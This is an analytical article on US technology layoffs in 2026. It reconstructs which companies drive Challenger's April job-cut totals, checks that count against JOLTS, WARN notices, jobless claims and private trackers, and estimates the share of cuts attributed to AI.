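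Amazon's announcement shows up clearly in Washington's January total, and Dell's filing in Texas's March total. Both states had high totals again in April, when Oracle, headquartered in Texas, and Microsoft, headquartered in Washington, were cutting staff.

### Oracle and Texas

A technology company very probably made most of the 19,712 job cuts in Texas. Nearly all the month's government cuts were probably in the District of Columbia, so without technology cuts, Texas could have reached that number only if almost every US job cut in warehousing, services, education, health care and consumer products had been there.

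Oracle is the obvious candidate. Its annual filing, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists Austin as its headquarters. In early April, Challenger wrote that Oracle had reportedly begun layoffs in late March but had not released a total. The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* (2026) reports that staff in the US, India, Canada and Mexico received termination emails from the spring onward.

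WARN notices give a rough idea of how many of the Texas cuts could be Oracle's. WARN Firehose's *Monthly WARN Layoff Report* (2026), which compiles the notices, lists 4,596 affected workers in Texas in April. If they all worked for other employers and Challenger counted every one, Oracle would account for about 15,100 of the Texas cuts. If other Texas employers cut as few jobs as they did in February, Oracle would account for about 19,100. Oracle therefore probably made up between 45% and 57% of April's technology total.

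The WARN notices also suggest that most of the cuts Challenger counted in Texas happened elsewhere. Challenger's Texas figure is more than four times the number of workers in the notices. The notices omit many smaller layoffs, but those could hardly explain a gap of 15,000 in one month. A worldwide reduction that Challenger assigned to Austin could explain it.

Oracle had not published a figure for Challenger to record. If Challenger entered 15,000 or more Oracle cuts in April, it must have relied on news reports or a partial disclosure. It could instead have waited for the annual filing, as it did with Dell. But Oracle's filing came out in June, when Challenger recorded 15,503 cuts across all technology companies, fewer than the 21,000 by which Oracle's workforce had shrunk. Challenger therefore did not enter the full reduction in June, which makes an earlier entry more likely.

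### Microsoft and Washington

Microsoft offered voluntary retirement to some of its US employees on April 23 but did not announce layoffs that month. The Washington Examiner's *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI* (2026) reported that the offer covered people up to the level of senior director whose age and years of service totaled at least 70, except those on sales incentive plans. The program was the first of its kind in the company's 51 years. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, later saw terms that included a lump sum of 8 to 39 weeks' base pay and up to five years of health coverage.

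The figure of 8,750 comes from Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026), which applied the 7% to Microsoft's 125,000 US employees. The percentage came from an unnamed person familiar with the plan and is rounded, so the number of eligible employees could have been from about 8,100 to 9,400.

Two of Challenger's figures for April fit an entry of about that size:

- Washington had 9,646 cuts. Without 8,750 for Microsoft it would have had 896, a little below its totals for February and March.
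- Employers across the country announced 9,295 cuts under voluntary severance and buyouts. Without Microsoft the figure would have been 545, compared with 361 in March and 163 in May.

If Challenger counted the offer in full, it counted people who had not yet decided whether to accept. Microsoft was to give employees the details on May 7, after which they had 30 days to respond, so nobody could have accepted by the end of April. Challenger is very unlikely to have counted the offer in May, when the formal offers went out, because Washington had only 2,214 cuts that month and the whole country had only 163 buyouts.

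The total of 9,295 buyouts is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is also close to April's 9,149 government cuts. A federal buyout would fit the total about as well as Microsoft's offer does. The total can include Microsoft's full offer or a federal buyout of nearly 9,000 people, but not both.

Microsoft is more likely than the federal cuts to account for the 9,295 job cuts attributed to buyouts, because its offer was certainly a buyout and the federal cuts are connected with buyouts only by their similar size. If Microsoft does account for the 9,295, most of the federal cuts must be listed under another reason. Closings (14,782) and cost-cutting (12,912) were both large enough to include them. A federal buyout is therefore less likely than the similar numbers alone suggest.

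Washington's total supports the case for Microsoft regardless of how Challenger classified the federal cuts. Even if the 9,295 buyouts were federal, some large employer must still account for the rise in Washington's cuts from 1,281 to 9,646. Challenger could have listed Microsoft's offer under cost-cutting instead.

### Meta and California

Meta announced on the same Thursday as Microsoft that it planned to cut 10% of its staff (Munis, 2026, *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year*). Small put the cut at about 8,000 jobs. These cuts belong in April's total because they were announced that month, but the state figures suggest that Challenger left them out.

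California, where Meta has its headquarters, had 8,645 cuts in April. If 8,000 of those were Meta's, all other employers in the state made only 645. California's lowest monthly total earlier in the year was 6,929, in March. WARN Firehose lists notices covering 5,947 workers in the state in April, and Challenger would have had to miss most of those for its California total to include all of Meta's cuts.

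Technology's national total is less conclusive. Subtracting Oracle's and Microsoft's cuts leaves between 5,500 and 9,500, so Meta's cuts would fit only if the remainder were near the top of that range, and there would be few left for other companies.

Meta's 8,000 cuts were more likely counted in May than in April, mainly because the April figures leave too little room for them. California's May total of 35,101 is large enough to include them. The May increase is not evidence for Meta in particular, since other large announcements must explain most of it.

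It is odd that Challenger would count Microsoft's offer in April and Meta's plan in May, since both became public on the same day. Challenger may have waited for Meta to begin notifying people, or it may have split Meta's cuts between the two months. If it had counted all 8,000 of Meta's cuts in April, technology's share would have been 45% in April and 34% in May, instead of 40% and 39%.

Snap, the owner of Snapchat, is a much smaller part of the total. JBizNews' *Artificial Intelligence Named Top Driver of U.S. Job Cuts* reported that Snap was cutting 16% of its global workforce in April, on the order of 1,000 jobs, and closing more than 300 open positions. It is unknown whether Challenger also counted the open positions.

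### How the reconstruction could be wrong

Another Microsoft buyout provides the strongest evidence against this account of April. In October 2026 the company offered voluntary exits to about 60,000 employees in the US, Canada, India and the UK. *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (Millward, 2026) estimated that 18,000 would leave if employees accepted at the same rate as in the spring. Yet Challenger recorded only 5,576 technology cuts in October and 6,949 in November.

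Challenger clearly did not count everyone eligible for the October offer, and it can't have counted 18,000 expected departures. If it followed the same practice in April, Microsoft's 8,750 should not be in that month's total. Challenger may have become more cautious after seeing how few people took the spring offer, or it may have been waiting for employees' answers, which were due in December, but there is no direct support for either explanation.

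Challenger therefore probably included Microsoft in its April count, but this is far from certain. It would become doubtful if Challenger confirmed that the 9,295 buyouts were federal and another employer accounted for Washington's total. Amazon is the most obvious alternative, but WARN Firehose lists only 1,599 affected Amazon workers in April, in two states, and some may belong to the January plan that Challenger had already counted.

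The case for Oracle is stronger because it doesn't depend on how Challenger treats buyouts. It would fail only if another technology company had a very large cut assigned to Texas. Dell could be that company if its reduction was split between March and April, but Challenger described Dell's cuts as part of March's total and gave no sign of a second entry.

News coverage of the April report doesn't establish which companies made up the technology total. HR Dive (2026), a publication for personnel managers, mentioned that Microsoft and Meta were investing heavily in AI, but didn't say that Challenger had counted cuts at either company. JBizNews said that Oracle had disclosed significant reductions during the period, but it gave no number and didn't connect them to the 33,361. A list of the April announcements from Challenger would show whether the total included cuts at any of these three companies.

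If the reconstruction is right, Oracle and Microsoft accounted for between 72% and 84% of April's technology cuts. Without their cuts, technology's share of all cuts that month would have been between 10% and 16%.

### What the companies carried out

Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, wrote in July that "more than 30%" of eligible employees had accepted the spring offer (Coleman, in *The latest in our company transformation*). Millward put the number at around 3,000. Microsoft had expected to spend roughly $900 million on the program, according to ArcaMax, a news syndicator. The company later reported that the expense was lower than expected, which suggests that it had planned for more departures.

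If Challenger recorded 8,750 cuts from the program, its April technology total included nearly 6,000 cuts that did not happen through that program. Counting only the 3,000 people who left would have lowered technology's share of all cuts from 40% to 36%.

Microsoft also cut about 4,800 jobs worldwide in July. It announced those cuts separately from the buyout, though they may have included some employees who had turned the buyout down. If Challenger counted all 4,800 in July, they made up nearly half of that month's 9,867 technology cuts.

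Oracle's workforce fell from about 162,000 to 141,000 in the year to May 31, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2026). Oracle spent $1.84 billion on severance and other exit costs, about five times as much as in the previous year. The drop of 21,000 can't confirm any particular figure for April, because it covers the full fiscal year and is net of new hires.

Most of the 21,000 jobs Oracle cut were probably outside the United States, since only 49,000 of its 141,000 remaining employees, or 35%, work in the country. If Oracle cut the same share of its US and foreign staff, about 7,300 of the lost jobs were in the US, and an April entry of 15,100 to 19,100 would include roughly 10,000 to 12,000 foreign jobs.

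Removing those foreign jobs would lower technology's share of April's cuts from 40% to between 30% and 32%. Also counting only the employees who actually left Microsoft would lower it to between 24% and 26%. These figures are probably too low for a fair comparison, since other industries' totals also include foreign jobs and planned cuts that employers never completed. Still, the 40% depends heavily on two entries and on Challenger's apparent choice to count them in full.

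The results of Amazon's plan are harder to trace. *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country* (Nickelsburg, 2026) cites an estimate by the workforce data company Revelio Labs that more than 11,000 tech workers in the state lost their jobs between May 2025 and April 2026. Amazon's January announcement alone covered 16,000 jobs. Many of those jobs were probably in other states or countries, and some of the people affected may still have been on the payroll in April.

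The available evidence on Meta's layoffs is only approximate. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that the company had laid off thousands of employees that year. This is consistent with a plan to cut about 8,000 jobs, but it doesn't show how many of those cuts Meta had made.

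## Do other data show the same concentration?

Other data also show that layoffs rose in technology-related industries in early 2026, but no official figure for technology's share of job losses is close to 40%. The information industry, which includes software publishers and web search companies, accounted for about 3% of US layoffs in April. Challenger mostly counts large announcements, whereas about four-fifths of private-sector layoffs that month were at workplaces with fewer than 250 employees.

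### Layoffs in the government's survey

JOLTS, a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 21,000 workplaces, is the best check on Challenger's total because it measures layoffs that employers have carried out in the United States. *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) first put April's layoffs and discharges at 1,692,000, and the Bureau lowered that to 1,667,000 a month later. Challenger's 83,387 cuts equal 5% of the revised figure, but they aren't a subset of it because some of the announced cuts would happen later, abroad or not at all.

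| Layoffs and discharges | April 2025 | April 2026, first estimate | April 2026, revised | Share of revised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 39,000 | 60,000 | 55,000 | 3.3% |
| Professional and business services | 480,000 | 449,000 | 448,000 | 26.9% |
| All other industries and government | 1,299,000 | 1,183,000 | 1,164,000 | 69.8% |
| Total | 1,818,000 | 1,692,000 | 1,667,000 | 100% |

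If technology companies had made 40% of April's layoffs, they would have laid off about 667,000 people. Employers in the information sector and in professional and business services together laid off only 503,000, and most of those employers were not technology companies.

Neither industry matches Challenger's Technology category. The official system classifies each workplace by its main activity, while Challenger classifies whole companies. The information industry includes software publishers and web portals, but also film studios, newspapers, broadcasters and telephone companies. Firms that design computer systems for clients belong to professional and business services, along with law firms, accountants, cleaning contractors and temporary-help agencies. An Amazon warehouse counts under transportation and warehousing, and a Dell factory would count under manufacturing.

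Contract workers add to the mismatch. JOLTS assigns them to the agency that employs them, so a contract programmer who loses a position at a software company may appear as a layoff in professional and business services. Buyouts are mostly missing from the layoff figures. JOLTS counts retirements as "other separations", which probably include most of the people who accepted Microsoft's spring offer.

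Layoffs in information, still the closer of the two industries, were 41% higher in April 2026 than a year earlier on the revised figures, and 50% higher in May. Employers in the industry laid off 2.0% of their workers in April, twice the rate for the whole economy. A year earlier, the rates were 1.4% in information and 1.1% in the whole economy. The exact increase is uncertain because the sample for a single industry is small, and one revision lowered the April estimate from 60,000 layoffs to 55,000.

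In professional and business services, by contrast, layoffs were 7% lower than in April 2025. Layoffs at the industry's computer services firms may have risen, but JOLTS has no separate figure for them, and any increase was smaller than the decline at the industry's other employers. Together, the two industries accounted for 30% of all layoffs in April 2026, compared with 29% a year earlier.

The monthly pattern only loosely matches Challenger's. The figures for June through September come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* (2026).

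| Month of 2026 | Technology cuts announced (Challenger) | Layoffs in information (JOLTS) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 22,291 | 50,000 |
| February | 11,039 | 53,000 |
| March | 18,720 | 60,000 |
| April | 33,361 | 55,000 |
| May | 38,242 | 51,000 |
| June | 15,503 | 54,000 |
| July | 9,867 | 38,000 |
| August | 6,103 | 42,000 |
| September | 10,799 | 46,000 |

Average monthly layoffs in information in JOLTS fell by 22% from the first half of the year to the third quarter, while Challenger's average monthly technology cuts fell by 62%. However, information layoffs peaked in March, before Challenger's two largest months. Some of the March layoffs may have come from plans that companies announced in January and February. JOLTS does not show exceptional layoffs in the industry in April, or a surge after the announcements of April and May.

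The survey also sorts private-sector layoffs by the size of the workplace. Workplaces with 5,000 or more employees laid off 28,000 people in April 2026, up from 18,000 a year earlier. Challenger counted more cuts than that in technology alone, although a large company may spread its layoffs over many smaller sites. Workplaces with fewer than 50 employees laid off 763,000 people, nearly half of the private total, and few of those layoffs would have appeared in Challenger's count.

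Layoffs at workplaces with at least 1,000 employees were 23% higher in April 2026 than in April 2025, which fits Challenger's picture of large companies cutting more. But in May they were 8% lower than a year earlier, so April's increase may have been noise.

### WARN notices

WARN notices are closer to Challenger's data because they also record plans, mostly those of larger employers. But the federal rules leave out many technology layoffs. *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, a 2022 Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper by Krolikowski and Lunsford, lists the main thresholds. The law applies to employers with at least 100 employees, who must give 60 days' notice when closing a site eliminates 50 or more full-time jobs, or when a layoff at one site affects at least 500 people. A layoff of 50 to 499 people requires notice only if it affects at least a third of the workforce.

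Because of the one-third rule, a technology company that lays off 400 of the 10,000 people at its headquarters doesn't have to file a notice under federal law, though some states have stricter rules. Buyouts and foreign layoffs don't require notices either.

April's notices show little concentration in technology. WARN Firehose lists 961 affected workers in information and another 702 at software publishers, who appear to be the Oracle workers on its list of companies. Together they equal about 8% of the 21,068 workers in the ten states with the most notices. Adding all 1,599 affected Amazon workers would raise that to 15%. Republic National Distributing, a drinks wholesaler, had the largest layoff on the list, affecting 3,269 workers in three states.

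These shares are rough because WARN Firehose's industry labels are incomplete. Its total for wholesale trade is 1,170 workers, about a third of the number it lists for Republic National Distributing alone. The industry figures may also be missing some technology layoffs. But technology would make up 40% of the ten-state total only if its companies had about 8,400 affected workers, five times the number listed in the two technology-related categories.

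Comparing WARN notices with Challenger announcements by state shows where the two sources differ most. Newsweek's *Map Shows US States Suffering Most Layoffs in 2026* (2026) gave WARN totals from January to about mid-May. The Challenger totals below cover January through April.

| State | Challenger cuts | Workers in WARN notices | Challenger cuts per worker in a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 37,065 | 11,239 | 3.3 |
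| Washington | 31,674 | 10,335 | 3.1 |
| California | 41,857 | 27,872 | 1.5 |
| Florida | 11,536 | 10,362 | 1.1 |
| New Jersey | 9,604 | 12,586 | 0.8 |

In Texas and Washington, where Dell, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters, Challenger's count was about three times the WARN count, a difference of about 47,000 jobs. In Florida and New Jersey the two counts were similar. Challenger tends to count large national job-cut plans in the state where the company has its headquarters, which would produce this pattern. Many of the 47,000 cuts were probably real but took place elsewhere, while others were buyouts or layoffs too small at any one site to require a notice.

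WARN notices also cover a very small share of total layoffs. Even if every notice ended in layoffs, the notices would account for about 1.5% of private-sector layoffs in JOLTS, according to Krolikowski and Lunsford. Revelio Labs' *Warning layoffs ahead* put the share between 1% and 6%. A low number of technology workers in the notices is therefore weak evidence that few lost their jobs.

### Jobless claims

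New claims for unemployment benefits did not point to a wave of layoffs in April. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026) reported 189,000 claims for the week ending April 25, down 26,000 from the week before and below the 212,000 economists had expected. Bloomberg's *US Jobless Claims Plunge to 189,000, Lowest Since 1969* (2026) took this as a sign that announced job cuts had not yet led to many layoffs.

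That week was unusual, though. The department later revised the figure to 190,000, which Econofact's *Did jobless claims one week in April 2026 reach the lowest level* (2026) confirmed as the lowest since 1969. The other three weeks of April averaged 213,667, and the full-month average differed from March's by only 250. The data better support the conclusion that claims were low and steady than that layoffs had suddenly fallen.

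Claims are also too broad a measure to test technology's share, because the national release doesn't divide them by industry. People filed about 831,000 new claims in the four weeks. If every technology cut in Challenger's April count had led to a US claim within the month, those claims would have made up 4% of the total, which ordinary weekly variation could have hidden.

Many laid-off technology workers would not have filed for unemployment benefits in April. Those with 60 days' notice were still on the payroll, and severance pay can delay or reduce benefits in some states. Krolikowski and Lunsford also point out that many laid-off people never claim them, and that the share who do varies over the business cycle.

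### Private trackers

Layoffs.fyi is a website that collects reports of technology layoffs around the world. NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026) included the site's totals for 2024 and 2025. It also gave a running total for 2026 of more than 92,000 layoffs at roughly 98 companies. TelecomLive's *Tech Layoffs cross 92,000 in April* (2026) gave the same two figures, almost certainly from the same tracker, and put April's layoffs at 45,800.

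That total is larger than Challenger's 33,361 mainly because it includes foreign jobs. Business Today's *Tech layoffs 2026* (2026) reported about 30,000 layoffs at Oracle, more than 12,000 of them in India, and nearly 8,000 at Meta. If the tracker used those figures, the two companies made up 83% of its April total. The Oracle figure may be too high, since the company's workforce fell by a net 21,000 over its fiscal year.

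The job-search platform TrueUp's tracker gives a very different figure for April. CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) cited TrueUp's count of about 18,600 technology layoffs that month, including announced cuts at Meta and Snap. Yet TrueUp's total for the year to mid-May was over 135,700, far above the Layoffs.fyi figure.

| Source | April 2026 | January–March 2026, monthly average | April compared with that average |
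|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, Technology | 33,361 | 17,350 | 1.9 times |
| Layoffs.fyi, as TelecomLive appears to report it | 45,800 | About 15,400 | 3.0 times |
| TrueUp, as CFO Brew reports it | About 18,600 | About 33,700 | 0.6 times |

April was therefore a peak in two of the counts and a fairly quiet month in the third. Oracle's layoffs are the most likely reason. They began at the end of March, so a tracker that dated them by the first termination emails could have put all 30,000 in that month. TrueUp's April total is too small to include them.

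The trackers agree more closely that 2026 was a heavy year for technology layoffs. By around the end of April, Layoffs.fyi had recorded 75% as many layoffs as in all of 2025. The average number of layoffs per company had also grown, from 278 in 2024 and 477 in 2025 to about 940 in 2026. But these trackers can't confirm technology's 40% share because they don't cover other industries.

### Do announcements predict layoffs?

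Announcements and notices may give early warning of layoffs even if they miss most of them. The evidence for this is better for WARN notices than for Challenger's data.

Krolikowski and Lunsford collected about 75,000 notices from 33 states and analyzed 28 of those states month by month. They tested whether the number of workers in the notices helped predict unemployment claims, the unemployment rate and employment over the next two months, after controlling for recent values of all three. An extra 1,000 workers in a state's notices predicted about 270 more unemployment claims the following month, compared with a state average of around 10,000, and employment growth about 2,100 jobs lower over two months. The predicted change in the unemployment rate was tiny, about 0.005 percentage points.

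They then combined the state data into a national index. From December 2000 through 2019, the index had a correlation of 0.81 with JOLTS layoffs at workplaces with at least 50 employees, but only 0.38 with layoffs at smaller ones. Adding the index to a standard forecasting model improved its predictions of the national unemployment rate more than two months ahead. Their test covered 2008 to 2019, and they tried to use only information that forecasters would have had at the time.

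These results cover the whole economy. A notice-based index can follow the business cycle well and still be a poor guide to one industry, especially if that industry's largest employers often fall outside the filing rules.

Company filings may offer another early measure. *Tracking Real Time Layoffs with SEC Filings* (Crane, Green and colleagues, 2024) counted layoffs that public companies disclosed in 8-K filings, which US securities rules require for major events. The counts moved closely with the business cycle, and companies sometimes disclosed layoffs in these filings before submitting WARN notices. The paper's forecasting results were preliminary. Monthly counts can also be very small. Of the 877 filings WARN Firehose tracked in April 2026, only 7 disclosed exit or disposal costs.

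Econbrowser found that Challenger's announcements helped predict JOLTS layoffs from quarter to quarter, and in February 2026 it expected layoffs to rise going into the year. JOLTS layoffs did not rise, averaging about 1.73 million a month from January through September, compared with 1.82 million in both April and September 2025. This suggests the link had weakened, though one failed prediction doesn't overturn a pattern that held over many years.

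The forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) warned in November that the link between Challenger's count of announced job cuts and actual layoffs had weakened. It considered WARN filings the better leading indicator.

Yosif (2026) made a similar argument in *A Lesson in Layoffs and Layoff Announcements*, written for the American Staffing Association, a trade group. Yosif found that since early 2022, average announced layoffs had risen by 274% while the average number of people seeking unemployment benefits had fallen by 51%. The starting point exaggerates the contrast, because employers announced only 55,696 cuts in the first quarter of 2022, about a quarter of the usual number for that time of year.

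Yosif's explanation is more persuasive than the percentages. Retail and technology companies make up about 21% of the Fortune 500 and 28% of the Fortune 100, so their announcements attract attention out of proportion to their share of the labor market. This would also explain how technology's share of announcements could rise sharply in April while national layoffs and claims hardly changed.

### Employment and hiring

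Technology's share of announced cuts was far larger than its share of US jobs. JOLTS doesn't publish employment levels, but dividing its counts of hires and separations by the corresponding rates gives a good estimate. The information industry had about 2.77 million jobs in April 2026, or 1.7% of roughly 159 million nationwide. Even if technology companies had three times as many US jobs as the information industry, their share would be only about 5%.

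The same calculation puts employment in information between 2.80 and 2.89 million in April 2025, so it fell by roughly 1% to 4% over the year, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *State Employment and Unemployment* (2026) found total payrolls essentially unchanged in 48 states. The decline is much smaller than technology's share of announced cuts might suggest.

Job openings in the information industry fell much more than employment did. The industry had 82,000 openings at the end of April 2026 (revised), down 39% from 134,000 a year earlier, while openings across the economy rose 7%. In May, it had 76,000 openings, down 30% from a year earlier.

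Actual hiring in the industry changed less, falling from 83,000 people in April 2025 to 78,000 in April 2026. Layoffs rose by 16,000, but fewer people quit or left for other reasons, so total departures rose by only 3,000. On these figures, the fall in hiring contributed more than the rise in departures to turning a small gain in employment into a small loss. In May, by contrast, hiring was up 2,000 from a year earlier and departures were up 9,000. Two months of survey data with sizable errors aren't enough to tell which mattered more.

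Challenger's data on hiring plans are too sparse to help much. The firm recorded 1,980 planned technology hires in April and, in its June report, 11,250 for May. Technology's share of all announced hiring plans rose from 20% to 58% between the two months. The information industry alone hired about 40 times as many people in April as technology companies had announced plans to hire, so nearly all hiring takes place without an announcement.

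In the text of the June release, the automotive industry leads the year in planned hires with 12,258, but the table in the same release gives technology 13,480. Andy Challenger's remark that technology had the most hiring plans of 2026 agrees with the table. Technology companies announced 83% of their total in May. Through April, they had announced only 2,230 planned hires, compared with 85,411 cuts.

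Demand for new workers had also weakened outside technology since early 2023. In the same newsletter as Yosif's article, Tim Hulley cited a 30% fall in US job openings between February 2023 and February 2026. The entry-level share of openings also fell, from 43% in March 2023 to 39% in March 2026, according to the job site ZipRecruiter.

Challenger's job-cut figures don't measure the effects of weak hiring. A company that leaves vacancies unfilled may never announce a cut, and a graduate who can't find a first job doesn't count as laid off.

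### The Seattle area

Official layoff notices in Washington state show a concentration close to the one in Challenger's national figures for April. According to Nickelsburg, state filings covered more than 4,000 layoffs in Washington's information sector by mid-May, ahead of the pace in both 2024 and 2025. Those layoffs account for about two-fifths of the 10,335 workers in the state's WARN notices. Amazon, Oracle and Meta were among the companies responsible. The effects of technology layoffs are easier to see around Seattle because Amazon and Microsoft are two of the main employers there.

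Washington's unemployment rate had also risen, from 4.5% in April 2025 to 5.2% in April 2026, when the national rate was 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In a headline, KUOW, the public radio station where Nickelsburg works, blamed technology layoffs for pushing the Seattle metropolitan area's rate above 5%. Haver Analytics (2026) listed Washington among the states with the highest share of covered workers receiving unemployment benefits in late March, at 2.28% compared with about 1.2% nationally.

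Technology can't be the whole explanation, because unemployment did not rise most in the states with the most technology cuts. Over the year, it fell from 5.4% to 5.3% in California and rose only from 4.1% to 4.3% in Texas. Six states, led by Connecticut and Florida, had larger increases than Washington. Rhode Island and New Jersey also had higher shares of workers receiving benefits.

Lisa Simon, the chief economist at Revelio Labs, told Nickelsburg that national technology layoffs had risen from about 2,000 a month between 2015 and 2019 to about 6,000. The higher figure is less than a third of the monthly average that Challenger recorded for technology from January through April 2026. Simon considered the lack of hiring a bigger change than the layoffs, because the hiring rate had fallen month after month.

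Job openings at the two largest employers differed sharply. Amazon still advertised more jobs than any other company in Washington after announcing 16,000 corporate cuts in January, though they may have been for different kinds of work from the jobs it cut. Microsoft's openings fell by 46% in a month, around the time of its buyout offer. For Seattle job seekers, that drop may have mattered as much as the buyout.

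### What the other data confirm

The rise in technology cuts is the best-supported of the April findings. Layoffs in the information sector were well above their 2025 level, and the Layoffs.fyi count was on course to exceed the previous year's total. The size of the increase is uncertain because Challenger's Technology category has no close equivalent in official statistics.

The other data give much less support for treating April as a turning point. Information-sector layoffs were higher in March, TrueUp's April count was below its first-quarter average, and jobless claims hardly moved. Challenger's April peak is probably due in good part to when a few large employers announced their plans.

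The 40% share covers only announced cuts. In JOLTS, the information sector's share of layoffs was about twice its share of jobs, while in Challenger's count, technology's share of cuts was at least eight times its share of jobs, if technology companies employ no more than 5% of US workers. Technology employees faced a higher risk of layoff than most workers in spring 2026, but the official data don't suggest that they made up close to 40% of the people losing jobs.

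## How many of the technology cuts were attributed to AI?

At most 64% of the technology cuts announced in April 2026 were attributed to AI, and the true share was probably at least 45%. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 33,361 technology cuts that month and listed 21,490 cuts across all industries under Artificial Intelligence. The firm publishes cuts by industry and by reason, but not by both together. The upper limit is the share if every AI-attributed cut was in technology, while the lower figure depends on how the firm classified Oracle's layoffs.

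### What puts a cut under AI

*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) points out that the report's Artificial Intelligence category, like its other categories, is based on the reasons employers give, so the count does not independently measure what caused each cut. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that many employers say only that they expect AI to cover the work.

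The firm's releases for March, April and May don't specify how directly AI has to be involved for a cut to be attributed to it. In the April release, Andy Challenger said technology companies were "often citing AI spend and innovation", according to Blumenfeld. The category may therefore include jobs cut to free up money for AI as well as jobs cut because AI is taking over the work.

Cuts listed under another reason may still have had something to do with AI, because some of Challenger's other categories, such as closings and buyouts, describe how an employer is cutting jobs rather than why. If a company closes a department because software can do its work, Challenger could reasonably list the cuts under either Closing or Artificial Intelligence.

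The AI category dates from 2023 and was small at first. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October 2023 Job Cuts Fall to Second-Lowest Point of the Year* (2023) counted 4,097 cuts through October of that year. By the end of 2024 the total since 2023 was 16,989, and employers attributed another 54,836 cuts to AI in 2025. More than half of the 2025 cuts came in October, with 31,039 recorded in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025).

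A separate category, Technological Update, covers less clear cases. Challenger, Gray & Christmas labeled it "possibly AI" in the table for 2025, when it accounted for 20,219 cuts. The label was "automation" in the March and May 2026 tables, but it was "possibly AI" again by July, when the firm used the category for the Montefiore nursing cuts.

The category had only 1,353 cuts from January through May 2026 and none in April, so including it would not change April's figures. It would affect comparisons with 2025 more, raising the AI count by 37% for 2025 but by less than 2% for the first five months of 2026. Some of the growth in AI-attributed cuts may therefore reflect clearer statements by employers or a change in how the firm classifies cuts.

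### The reasons given in April

AI was the most common reason for job cuts in April, as it was in March. Blumenfeld gives the figures for the four largest categories, and the others come from subtracting running totals in the firm's March and May tables.

| Reason | Cuts announced in April 2026 | Share of all cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | 21,490 | 26% |
| Closing | 14,782 | 18% |
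| Cost-cutting | 12,912 | 15% |
| Voluntary severance and buyouts | 9,295 | 11% |
| Market and economic conditions | 7,955 | 10% |
| Restructuring | 4,391 | 5% |
| Demand downturn | 3,518 | 4% |
| All other reasons | 9,044 | 11% |
| Total | 83,387 | 100% |

AI ranked lower over the year to date. Employers had attributed 49,135 cuts to it by the end of April, 16% of the total, behind market and economic conditions (53,058) and closings (52,187).

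### How many of April's AI cuts were in technology?

At most 64% of the technology industry's 33,361 job cuts in April were attributed to AI, and the share was that high only if every AI-attributed cut was at a technology company. At least 11,871 technology cuts, or 36%, must have been listed under another reason. Microsoft's buyout offer would make up about three-quarters of those 11,871 cuts if Challenger counted it in full and listed it as a buyout.

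The tables give no useful lower limit on the number of technology cuts attributed to AI. Employers outside technology announced 50,026 cuts in April, more than twice the number attributed to AI across all industries, so in principle every AI-attributed cut could have been in another industry. That is very unlikely, since Andy Challenger called Technology "the primary industry citing" AI in the release for May, though he gave no number.

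Challenger, Gray & Christmas has published only parts of a breakdown of AI-attributed cuts by industry. It said that employers cited AI for most of May's 5,731 FinTech cuts, and Blumenfeld reported that AI was the main reason for cuts at chemical companies in 2026. News reports on later editions, including those by Human Resources Director and CFO Dive (2026), also give the industry and AI totals separately.

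The missing figure can be estimated from Oracle's layoffs, which probably made up between 15,100 and 19,100 of April's technology cuts. Artificial Intelligence was the only reason with that many cuts. If this estimate is right and all of Oracle's cuts were counted under one reason, at least 45% of technology cuts that month were attributed to AI.

Closings were only about 300 cuts below the low estimate for Oracle, so their size alone doesn't rule out that Challenger counted Oracle's cuts there. But closings were nearly as high in March (13,931) and May (14,546), which suggests that April's figure came from the usual mix of employers rather than one very large entry. The bigger risk is that the Oracle estimate is wrong. If Challenger listed Oracle's cuts under a reason other than AI, AI's share of technology cuts would probably have been below 30%, because few technology cuts remain after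 Oracle's and Microsoft's.

The same method gives rough results for the first three months of the year:

- In January, AI accounted for at most 28% of technology cuts, because the 16,000 at Amazon were too many to fit in the AI category. The limit falls to 24% if AI was the reason for more than half of the chemical industry's cuts through April, since nearly all of those came in January.
- In February, the limit was 42%. CFO Dive names Block among the companies that announced AI-driven layoffs, and its cuts of more than 4,000 would bring the share to at least 36%.
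- In March, the limit was 82%. Dell's cuts, probably 9,400 or more, were too many for any category except AI and closings. If Challenger listed them under AI, the share was at least 50%.

If Challenger listed cuts at Block, Dell and Oracle under AI, about 33% to 55% of technology cuts from January through April were attributed to AI. Dell's inclusion is the least certain of the three, and without it the lower figure would be 22%.

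### AI cuts and technology cuts through November

AI-attributed cuts and technology cuts rose together in the spring and fell together in the summer, but in November only the AI count rose sharply. The table's last column shows the largest share of technology cuts that AI could have accounted for in each period.

| Period in 2026 | AI-attributed cuts, all industries | Technology cuts, all reasons | Highest possible AI share of technology cuts |
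|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7,624 | 22,291 | 34% |
| February | 4,680 | 11,039 | 42% |
| March | 15,341 | 18,720 | 82% |
| April | 21,490 | 33,361 | 64% |
| May | 38,579 | 38,242 | 100% |
| June | 14,029 | 15,503 | 90% |
| July | 10,970 | 9,867 | 100% |
| August and September | 7,423 | 16,902 | 44% |
| October | 1,265 | 5,576 | 23% |
| November | 20,992 | 6,949 | 100% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 178,450 | 71% |

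The AI figures for February, June, July, and August and September combined come from subtracting one published running total from another. The 71% for the full period is lower than the ratio of the two totals, 80%, because it leaves out any AI-attributed cuts beyond that month's technology total.

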